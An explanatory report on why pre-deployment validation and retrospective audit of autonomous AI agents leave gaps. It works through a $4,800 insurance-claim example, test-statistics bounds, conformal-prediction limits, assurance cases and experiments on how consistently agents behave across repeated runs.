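# Limits of pre-deployment validation and retrospective audit for autonomous AI agents

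## Validation, audit and the decision that falls between them

Banks, insurers and other regulated organisations usually gain confidence in an automated system at two points. In pre-deployment validation, they test and review the system before release to judge whether it is fit for its intended use. In retrospective audit, they later examine records of what the system did, either on a routine schedule or because something went wrong. Both practices predate AI agents, and in banking they developed around models that turn data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A person or a fixed program then acted on the estimate. An AI agent takes that action itself, for example by issuing a payment, editing a record or sending a message. It acts after validation has finished and before the audit begins, and it may be using facts that nobody had during testing.

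### Agents and actions

The US standards institute, NIST, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software, the ordinary program code that gives the model tools. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act on other systems as well as produce text. NIST limits its inquiry to agents whose actions "affect external state", meaning that they cause persistent changes outside the agent system. An action is a step that causes such a change, such as making a payment, changing a database or sending a message. In software it is usually a tool call, a structured request from the model that the surrounding program carries out. Sending a letter is an action in this sense, but drafting it is not. An action is pending from the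 agent's choice until the effect, which can take milliseconds or days.

One request from a user can turn into a long chain of steps that nobody can write out beforehand, because each step depends on what the last one turned up. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of a user who asks the company's model, Claude, to file the receipts from a business trip. Claude plans the work, then transcribes each photo, pulls out the amount and the vendor, picks an expense category and submits the claim through the employer's system. The system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. Claude does not know the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy from the shared drive. With the user's consent, it reads the policy, revises the plan and continues. Anthropic describes this as a loop of planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting.

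Anthropic also lists four components that determine what an agent does: the model, the harness (its instructions and guardrails), the tools, and the environment with its files and systems. The same agent can access different data and cause different damage on a company laptop than on a private phone. A validator who tests only the model therefore leaves the other three components untested.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and found that most chains of steps in commercial use were still short. Of the 86 systems analysed, all in production or pilot use between April and November 2025, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Finance and banking was among the leading fields. The researchers recruited respondents largely through their own networks and events, and the field has changed since, so the figures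 are more useful for understanding careful early practice than for estimating how agents are used today.

### What validators do

The fullest official description of validation comes from banking. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other US bank regulators and which leaves generative and agentic AI outside its scope, divides the work into three components:

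- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators assess the design of the model: its assumptions, its choice of data, the judgments its developers made, and the tests they ran.
- **Outcomes analysis.** Validators compare the model's outputs with what then happened in the world, for instance by running it on past cases whose results they know.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff evaluate whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change.

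Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, built six variants of an artificial credit scorecard and planted faults in four. In one, the deployed rules put applicants with a credit utilisation of exactly 0.8 into the wrong band, which understated their probability of default by 4.6 percentage points. The scorecard still declined them at the cutoff, so comparing decisions alone would have missed the fault, but a test at the boundary value found it. In another, the developer's note described the predictions as acceptably accurate, although one segment of borrowers had 45 defaults against an expected 20. Both findings are about the system, one about a rule and the other about a group of borrowers, and would be equally true whoever applied next.

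Validators need some independence from the developers, and the expertise and standing to get a model changed. The Federal Reserve calls the result "effective challenge". Validation normally comes before first use, though a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it limits that use or monitors the model more closely. The regulators write that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

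Monitoring runs between validation and audit, while the system is working, but it usually tracks trends over many cases. Staff review performance in reports whose frequency depends on how much new data there is and how much the model matters to the bank. Such a report might show that an agent's errors had doubled since the spring, but it would not ordinarily stop a particular payment. An organisation could build a monitor that examines each output and can block it before it takes effect, but that is a different instrument, a *pre-action check*, which assesses one pending action and can allow it, hold it, refuse it or send it to a reviewer.

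Many agents are validated less thoroughly than bank guidance would suggest. Pan and colleagues report that 75% of teams used no formal benchmarks, partly because suitable ones did not exist for their tasks, and relied instead on expert feedback or live comparisons between versions. Some apparent limits of validation may therefore only reflect validation that teams have not yet done.

### What auditors do

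"Audit" covers several activities. A bank's internal auditors check whether developers and validators follow a rigorous process, and generally do not repeat the validators' tests. In banking terms, this makes them the third line of defence, behind developers and validators. A retrospective audit in the narrower sense examines the records of individual cases to find out what happened.

Insurance offers a recent example that doesn't involve AI. After the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, State Farm's policyholders filed about 11,300 residential claims. State examiners reviewed 220 of them, about 2%, and found 398 violations of state law in 114, including late investigations and underpayments, according to the California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026). Such an examination typically takes several months.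 The department explained that it could assess the company's methods thoroughly because State Farm had already been making payment decisions, so the audit relied on past actions. The audit was still valuable, because its findings led to legal action and to orders to speed up outstanding payments.

Sampling theory explains why examiners can work with so few files. According to NAIC's *Revisions to Section D. Standards of Chapter 14* (2014), a draft chapter for the handbook of US state insurance examiners, if about 5% of files contain an error, a random sample of 203 is enough to estimate the rate to within three percentage points at 95% confidence. Under many states' laws, an error rate above 7% in claims handling creates a presumption that the insurer has a general practice of breaking the rules. A lower rate gives no safe harbour, since some laws treat every breach as a violation. An examiner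 can therefore learn a good deal about an insurer without ever seeing the particular claim that went wrong. Like validation, routine audit of this kind mainly produces a judgment about a body of work. An audit that follows a complaint or an accident does examine the particular case, but only after the damage has drawn attention to it.

Some researchers use the word more broadly still. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) propose "auditing" as continuous statistical monitoring of a deployed system for breaches of set constraints, such as fairness or safety, which is monitoring in the terms used above. They also recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found it biased against Black defendants, and its developer answered that it was fair by another measure. Both sides could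 defend their account of what happened because they had not agreed on what would count as a failure.

### The $4,800 claim

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example that connects the procedures. An insurer allows a claims agent to approve payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves one at $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior approval. The payment system still has the agent's approval on record and pays on that basis. The approval was valid when the agent gave it but stale by the time the payment went out.

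| Procedure | When it takes place | Question | Likely result for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Before release | Is this system fit for this use? | The agent passes: it respects the $5,000 limit |
| Ongoing monitoring | During operation, over many cases | Does the system still perform as expected? | At most, one more error in a periodic rate |
| Pre-action check | After the agent's choice, before the effect | May this action go ahead now? | The payment waits for senior review |
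| Retrospective audit | After the effect | What happened? | The missing review comes to light, if auditors open the file |

Suppose the validators tested the agent well, using claims at $4,999, $5,000 and $5,001 and several hundred closed files. The agent would have passed, and deservedly, because approving $4,800 under a $5,000 limit was the right decision. An imaginative validator might also have tested a claim whose estimate changes after approval. That test would have exposed the weakness in the workflow, and the obvious repair would have been to check the amount again just before paying. Validation can therefore catch this type of failure, but the validators could not have examined this particular payment because the customer had not yet filed the claim.

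Auditors, by contrast, can see the mistake plainly, because the file contains the approval, the new estimate and the payment, each with its date. But by then the money has already been paid out, and if they sample at the rate California's examiners did, they have only about a one in fifty chance of opening the file.

The example is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the harm is modest, the insurer can repair it, and the remedy is not new. If the insurer paid $4,800 for a $7,200 loss, it can pay the difference. If it paid the full $7,200, a senior reviewer can still examine the claim afterward. Bhadane and colleagues want a controller that cancels an earlier approval when the facts behind it change, but they concede that comparing the amount with the threshold at the time of payment would have detected the increase.

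Some insurers already put a check at this point. In Australia, Allianz uses seven agents in sequence on claims of up to AUD 500 for food spoiled in a power cut, as the company describes in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. The agents verify the cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for fraud and work out a payout, and then a member of staff makes the payment decision. Allianz reports that this design cut processing and settlement time by 80%, so having a person at the last step did not cancel out the gain in speed, at least for claims this small and uniform.

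### A weak claim and a strong claim

Discussions of this gap tend to make two claims together. The weaker one is that validators assess a system, not the individual cases it will later handle. This is true by definition, because validators finish before those cases exist, and hardly anyone disputes it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the point in practical terms, saying that some problems may appear only in real use and that pre-deployment evaluation is inadequate for them. One of its examples is reliance on outdated information, which is what went wrong with the $4,800 claim. *Before the Tool Call* (2026), which proposes a standard for authorising agents' actions one at a time, applies the same point to the training that developers use to make models behave well. Such training shifts a model's overall behaviour but does not guarantee any individual output.

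The strong claim is that the gap causes serious harm which a check before the action would prevent. *Right-to-Act* (2026) comes close to making this claim. It argues that access controls, safety filters, policy checks and after-the-fact audit are all necessary but still leave open whether a given decision should be able to take effect at all. (It groups those mechanisms under "validation", a much wider use of the word than a bank's.) This may well be correct as an argument about architecture, but evidence is still needed to show that leaving the question open has caused anyone a loss.

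Little of that evidence comes from the proposals themselves. Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted cases and found that their controller identified all 15 approvals that had gone stale, while a simpler design identified none. They wrote the cases and the rules, and they chose a comparison design that could not check a second time. They acknowledge this and add that the counts do not estimate how often such failures occur in production. Two of the four researchers use email addresses at a domain called runctrl, which suggests a commercial interest in the result.

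Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) makes a serious case for the other side. It examined 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, of which about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The paper accepts the weak claim that pre-deployment evaluations alone cannot fully characterise how agents behave in use, but it recommends better monitoring and easy ways for people to step in. It warns that requiring human approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anything safer.

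These figures need care because Claude classified the calls and tended to see human involvement where there was none, and because the researchers could not tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are comparatively easy to find, and no more than a few percent were for finance. Even 0.8% of that sample is about 8,000 irreversible actions. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in opposing mandatory approvals. But it objects to requiring human approval for every action, and a pre-action check can be an automatic rule that applies only to payments above a certain size. Whether such a rule is worth having depends on how much harm it prevents and how much legitimate work it delays.

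The following sections test the strong claim. Supporting it requires evidence that competent validation had little chance of preventing some harmful actions, and that the information needed to recognise those actions was available before they took effect. It also requires evidence that a check using that information stops such actions while keeping delays and false alarms tolerable.

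## What test statistics say about the next decision

Validators can calculate how much a run of passed tests reveals about an agent's failure rate. This short calculation shows how an agent can pass thousands of tests and validators can still not know how it will handle an unusual case.

### What a clean test run rules out

Suppose an agent passes n test cases in a row, and that validators drew those cases at random from the work it will do. Call its true failure rate p. If the results are independent, the chance of n passes is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

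p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent passes all n tests, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n once n exceeds about thirty, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A single failure would raise the limit, so n tests cannot give a lower one.

| Clean tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with 50,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
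| 10 | 26% | 13,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 15 |
| 150,000 | 0.0020% | 1 |

Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with 15 failures a day for an agent that takes 50,000 actions a day. An agent that fails once in 10,000 actions on average would produce about five failures a day, or more than 1,800 a year, and would have a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Whether five failures a day is alarming depends on what they are. An insurer with five small overpayments in 50,000 would be far below the 7% threshold that many examiners use, but five deleted customer databases would be much more serious.

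The failure rate for some kinds of claim could also be much higher than the overall limit. Suppose the loss estimate rose between approval and payment, as it did with the $4,800 claim, in only 10 of the 10,000 test claims. For that type of claim, n is 10 and the upper limit is about 26%. This is consistent with the overall limit of 0.03%, because the type makes up only 0.1% of all claims. An agent that failed on 26% of claims of this type would add only 0.026 percentage points to its overall failure rate, so nearly all the failure that the overall limit allows could be in one rare kind of claim.

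The 26% is an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. If the workflow failed on every claim with a revised estimate, the first of the ten would have exposed the fault. Intermittent faults are harder to catch. An agent that fails on one such claim in five has about an 11% chance of passing all ten. For a type that never comes up in testing, n is zero and the limit is 100%. A type that accounts for one claim in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random set of 10,000, yet it would arrive about five times a day.

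The risk of failure also grows with the number of actions in a chain. If each action fails with probability p, the chance that at least one of k actions fails is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) applies this formula to flight software that handles ten or more inputs a second. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten actions and about 40% over fifty. With p at 0.01%, it is only 0.1% over ten actions. The formula assumes that p stays constant and that failures are independent. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for an agent, which may repair an early mistake or build every later step on it. Validators can avoid this problem by testing whole tasks and counting tasks instead of actions, but they will then get fewer tests for the same effort.

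If a script produced the 10,000 cases from 500 templates, and the agent's success depends mostly on the template, the tests provide about as much information as 500 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.6%. The limit covers only failures that the grader can recognise.

### Very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in systems where one failure can kill. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a flight system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Its mean time to failure would be about ten billion hours. Running one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

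Butler and Finelli also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. They extended that trend to the level a flight system needs and found that 23 bugs would have to be fixed, and that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

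Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian reasoning to work out what a clean record predicts. In Bayesian reasoning, an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees t0 hours without failure should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t0/(t0 + t). A clean record therefore supports only even odds of a second clean record of the same length. For the claims agent, 10,000 clean tests give even odds that its next 10,000 actions, less than five hours' work, will be clean, and about a one in six chance of a clean day. The same starting point leads to the 3/n limit given earlier, so the pessimism does not depend on using Bayesian statistics.

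Debugging brings diminishing returns because it first removes the faults that cause frequent failures. In test data from a command and control system, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure at the 40th failure and 70 times at the 130th. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

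The best-known version of the calculation, in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), concerns self-driving cars. By the 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, and more if any occurred, to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. To show that the fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, the same cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

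Only part of this carries over to office work. Testing is hard when the failure is rare, and Kalra and Paddock calculate that for reported crashes, which are far more common than deaths, the same fleet could show with 95% confidence that it matches the human rate after about a month of perfect driving. Testing time also depends on how often the system receives inputs. Butler and Finelli found that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs a second to 1.32 years for one with a single input a day. They set the slower case aside because flight systems are never that slow, but an insurer can run many copies of a claims agent in parallel on old files. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, which is expensive but possible. An insurer that could tolerate an error only once in ten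 million actions, perhaps because one such error would ruin it, would need 30 million.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. They wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the doubt was now whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that marks each result right or wrong can be trusted. The same doubts apply to an agent tested on copied files with imitation tools.

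### From the average to the single case

All these limits describe a rate over many cases, so they are average guarantees. A customer or reviewer with one pending payment would rather have a case-specific guarantee, which gives the probability of failure in that case. Statisticians have studied the difference most closely in conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the 1990s to put reliable error margins around any predictive model's output.

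Suppose an insurer has a model that predicts repair costs. Staff take 999 closed claims that were not used to build the model and record how far each prediction was from the true cost. They sort these errors from smallest to largest and pick the 950th, which is $1,200. If the model predicts $4,300 for a new claim, they report a range of $3,100 to $5,500. The true cost will fall inside such a range at least 95% of the time.

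If the new claim comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 950 in 1,000 chance of being among the smallest 950. This requires only that the claims are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have been the new one. The result holds for small samples and for any model, however poor, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses, although a poor model produces wide ranges.

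This guarantee still holds only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If patients under 25 made up 5% of the total, the ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients overall, provided they were right for everyone else.

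One would therefore like a method whose ranges are right 95% of the time for each exact description of a patient, whatever the data look like. Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method of this kind exists when descriptions vary continuously. The proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook goes roughly as follows:

1. Pick one exact description, x, and any outcome, y, however extreme. Because descriptions vary continuously, the past data will almost certainly contain no case that matches x exactly.
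2. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one except that, with some tiny probability, a case has the description x and the outcome y. If that probability is small enough, data from the two worlds are practically indistinguishable.
3. In the second world, practically every case with description x has outcome y. A method that keeps its promise there must include y in its range for x at least 95% of the time.
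4. The method cannot tell which world it is in, so it must do the same in the real one. As y was arbitrary, it must do this for every conceivable outcome, and its range for x is infinitely wide on average.

A newer proof, in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026), quantifies the failure when outcomes are bounded. It shows that the answers from such a method are, on average, at least as large as those from a method that ignores the data and returns every possible outcome 95% of the time and an empty answer otherwise. If repair costs lie between zero and $100,000, the method's ranges must be at least $95,000 wide on average. If the outcome is whether an action is right or wrong, the method must nearly always answer that it could be either.

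Barber and colleagues then asked whether a method could meet a weaker guarantee of 95% accuracy for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. One crude method is to give everybody a 99.5% range. The ranges are then wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, so even if every error falls in one group that makes up 10% of patients, the ranges are wrong for at most 5% of that group. But 99.5% ranges are usually far too wide to be helpful, and Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. The same arithmetic applies to the claims agent, whose permitted failures could all fall in one rare type of claim.

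### What restores a case-specific guarantee

These results apply to methods that assume only that the data share a common source, and several kinds of further assumption lead to different results. The simplest is that descriptions come from a short list and each occurs many times, so staff can apply the ranking argument to each one separately. They can also apply it to groups that they define in advance, such as men under 25, and get 95% accuracy within each group. The method then uses only the group's own past cases, and at the 95% level it needs at least 19 of them to give a finite range. A type of claim that has occurred only ten times therefore gets no usable answer.

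The guarantee can cover more than a few fixed groups without covering every conceivable group. Barber and colleagues show that it is achievable for a restricted family of groups, such as all patients within some distance of a given patient, if the family is simple enough for the amount of data. Another option is to assume smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. This rules out the isolated spike on which the proof depends, and the guarantee then holds approximately and improves with more data. The strongest assumption is a complete model. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if costs follow a straight-line relationship with normally distributed errors of constant spread, the textbook regression interval is exactly right for every individual description.

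Each of these assumptions needs justification, and smoothness is doubtful for software. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 1993 that digital systems turn inputs into outputs discontinuously, so engineers cannot reason from one input to similar ones the way they can with a steel beam. The claims agent's rules, for example, treat $4,999 and $5,001 differently. Language adds more discontinuities, because one "not" in a customer's letter can reverse the correct action.

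The theorem applies to cases that vary continuously, so strictly it does not cover claim files, which are made of text. This exception makes little practical difference, because almost no file ever recurs word for word. A more important limit is that the theorem concerns what anyone can infer about a case from *other* cases. Someone who looks up the current estimate and compares it with $5,000 is examining the case itself. The theorem therefore does not count against pre-action checks that work on known facts and rules, but it does count against a check that relies on a model's confidence score if its designers promise a given accuracy for each individual action.

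### When the inputs or the system change

Every guarantee so far assumes that test cases and real cases come from the same source. When they don't, statisticians call it *distribution shift*. A change in the agent's surroundings can cause this even if nobody changes the agent.

Suppose the claims agent fails on one in five claims whose estimate rises after approval, and such claims are 0.1% of the total. It makes about ten of these errors a day. Then a storm leads adjusters to revise many of their first estimates, and the share rises to 2%. The agent now makes about 200 such errors a day, although it behaves exactly as it did in testing. Validators can recalculate the overall failure rate by reweighting if they know the new mix of claims and the failure rate for each type, but they have no test results for a type of claim that did not exist before the storm.

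Changes to the system more directly break the link between test results and the next decision. A reworded prompt or an updated payment tool creates a combination that nobody has tested. On Littlewood and Strigini's view, every change resets n to zero, even for ordinary programs. They argued that a repair may introduce a new fault of any size, and that the only way to become confident it hasn't seems to be to run the program for a long time again.

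Rerunning 10,000 stored cases overnight after a change is much easier than flying a plane for 10,000 hours. But the team has to know that something changed, and it may not if an outside supplier updates a tool. Also, once developers have adjusted the agent until it passes a particular set of cases, those cases are no longer a random sample of its work, so the 3/n limit no longer follows from them.

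*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a fuller list of what statistical testing requires. Testers must sample from an accurate profile of real use, reproduce the real environment and judge each result correctly. They must also show that nothing relevant changes over time, whether through software updates, exposure to attackers or data building up inside the system. Attackers are a particular problem for agents that handle money, because a fraudster who finds a weakness will send the same kind of claim repeatedly, and no random sample represents that. The calculation also assumes that p is a stable property of the agent, but the experiments in the next section show that current agents do not always behave the same way on the same case.

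### Better use of the same tests

Validators can respond to the problem of rare cases by no longer sampling in proportion to traffic. In stratified testing they divide the work into types beforehand and test each one on its own. It takes 299 clean tests to bring the upper limit for a type below 1%, so a budget of 10,000 tests is enough for 33 types. Under proportional sampling the type with ten cases had a limit of 26%, so this is a large gain at no extra cost in tests. (Each limit can be wrong, and with 33 of them at 95% confidence, one or two might be.)

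The method has two limits. First, each yes-or-no feature of a claim doubles the number of types, so ten features produce 1,024 types, and testing each one 299 times would take more than 300,000 tests. Second, validators can only sample types that somebody has thought of, which may not include a revised estimate.

### Evidence from outside the tests

The even-odds result assumes that observers start from complete ignorance, which they rarely do. Suppose engineers have examined a system's design and construction thoroughly enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without failure then make another 10n failure-free hours likely, even on conservative assumptions about the remaining 5%. For the claims agent, 10,000 clean tests would make another 100,000 clean actions (two days of work) likely.

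Operators can add to the evidence during service. A new aircraft type might need a guarantee for a billion hours over its life, but only for about 100,000 hours in its first year, when few planes are flying. With the tenfold multiplier, 10,000 hours of testing would support that. A first year without failures would then support a guarantee for the second, and so on. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that this exposes early users to greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the point but consider the practice ethical if the risk is already tolerable at the start. An insurer could do something similar by giving an agent a low payment limit at first and raising it slowly, as long as the agent keeps doing the same kind of work.

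The 95% confidence is hard to justify for AI agents. Engineers get that confidence by understanding how a system works inside, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning because developers arrive at its behaviour by experiment and cannot inspect the reasons for it. A developer's track record is a weak substitute. If a company's previous ten agents all turned out well and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula (n + 1)/(n + 2) gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too. That is far too low for a system whose failures must be very rare, and it assumes that the eleventh agent resembles the other ten.

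Engineers who certify aircraft supplement testing with an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides one main claim about the system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the claims agent, the main claim might be that no payment above $5,000 goes out without senior review. Two supporting claims would be that the payment system checks the latest estimate against the limit when it makes a payment, and that the agent has no other way to send money. Engineers could establish both by inspecting ordinary program code and access settings, and neither depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

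Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach for AI in general. They would trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler parts that engineers can fully verify, a design called runtime assurance that a later section covers. Their main evidence that assurance can work without impossible amounts of testing is commercial aviation, where the safety record supports the claim that aircraft meet failure targets of about one in a billion hours. The recommendation works best where someone can state the rule precisely. No comparable inspection would establish that the agent always judges correctly whether a customer's story is plausible.

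Even for well-understood software, there is less evidence that assurance practices work than their reputation suggests. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had recorded how often recommended methods succeed, such as how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. They added that users of IEC 61508, a widely used industrial safety standard, still could not agree on what following it allows them to claim about a system's reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves describe searching for hazards as an inexact science that depends on skill and experience, and they regard assumptions about the environment as one of the most likely sources of mistakes. If nobody lists a revised estimate as a hazard, the assurance case will contain no claim about it, and the $4,800 payment will go out with complete paperwork.

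## Experiments on whether tested agents behave the same way again

A benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that an AI system gets right when it tries each one once. Anyone relying on an agent for a particular decision also needs to know whether it would do the same thing again, for example whether an agent that handled a claim correctly in testing will handle that claim, or one very like it, correctly next week. The upper limits in the previous section depend on the assumption that the failure rate p is a fixed property of the agent. Experiments that repeat the same tasks show how far that assumption holds.

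### Success on every try

The standard measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. It comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a simulated customer service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. It falls as k grows, unlike pass@k, which is the chance of at least one success in k tries. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, pass^k is p^k. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time then has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row.

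In practice, repeated tries are rarely independent, because some tasks are harder than others and stay hard on every try. Suppose two agents try each of 100 tasks eight times, and both average 90% success. Agent A has a 90% chance on every task, so it completes about 43 of them on all eight tries. Agent B always succeeds on 90 tasks and always fails on the other ten, so it completes 90 on all eight tries. Any other agent with a 90% average falls between these two figures.

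Validation is much more useful for agent B, because running each task once finds all ten failures. Developers can then fix those failures or assign the tasks to someone else. Running each task once with agent A also finds about ten failures, but a second run would find mostly different ones, because agent A is equally likely to fail at any task.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured consistency on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change the names, word order or layout but keep the same logic. The researchers ran every question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate pass^4, the chance that four runs are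 all correct. A model that is right five times out of six has a single-try score of 83%, but its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of the six runs avoid the failure.

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but on average they got all four variants right four times each in 86% of families. The table gives results for five of the 18 models, and its last column shows what 16 independent tries would have produced.

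| Model | One try | All four tries at one question | All 16 tries in a family | 16 tries if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

All five models did far better than they would have if each try were independent, because tries at the same question tend to fail together. GPT-6.2 Astra behaves much like agent B. Requiring four correct answers in a row lowers its score by only 0.3 points, so when it fails a question, it nearly always fails every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

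Failures on variants of a question, by contrast, are almost independent of each other. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 80.5% of families, close to the 77.4% expected if failures on the four questions in a family were independent. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had only one question that the model failed at least once, and it answered the other three correctly all six times.

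Human reviewers had checked that the four questions in one spatial reasoning family followed the same logic, yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 runs (72%) and the other three questions in 11 of 324 (about 3%). A validator who had tested only those three would have greatly underestimated the failure rate on the fourth. This is direct evidence against assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes, which was one of the ways to restore a case-specific guarantee.

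These figures do not estimate how often an insurer's agent would fail, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly during development. Errors in reading images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models were right on all 16 tries 83% to 97% of the time. The models also worked without tools and answered in a single turn. Individual volunteers, working without aids such as calculators, got 90.8% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. The volunteers did not repeat the questions 16 times, so their consistency cannot be compared with the models'.

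### The same task, five runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that use tools over several steps. They ran the agents on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the tools and made some tool calls fail. Where they could, they set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in the output, to zero. Any remaining differences between runs then came from sources such as rounding and server load.

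Of the study's twelve metrics, outcome consistency is the closest to pass^k. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the agent's five runs that succeed, and the metric is the average over all tasks. Five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the metric is designed not to reflect how capable the agent is.

Outcome consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved substantially, but a combined reliability score rose only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they can solve a task in more ways. Most agents handled failed tool calls well, but many were sensitive to rewording that kept the meaning, such as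 "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

The results on confidence are the most relevant to a single decision. After each task, the agents rated how sure they were that they had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence, and recent models are noticeably better at this. Discrimination, the ability to rate failures lower than successes, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Calibration alone isn't enough to decide which tasks to escalate to a reviewer. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are the same for failures and successes.

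The tests also revealed specific faults. On τ-bench, agents most often broke the rules by charging or refunding the wrong amount, and the most recent models had the fewest breaches overall. An insurer could use both results when choosing a model for its claims agent.

The study used only one set of scaffolding software per benchmark and relied on a language model to judge breaches. Its newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the strongest. GPT-6.2 Astra's near-perfect repeatability on short questions suggests that newer models may be more consistent, but two runs of a longer task have many more chances to diverge.

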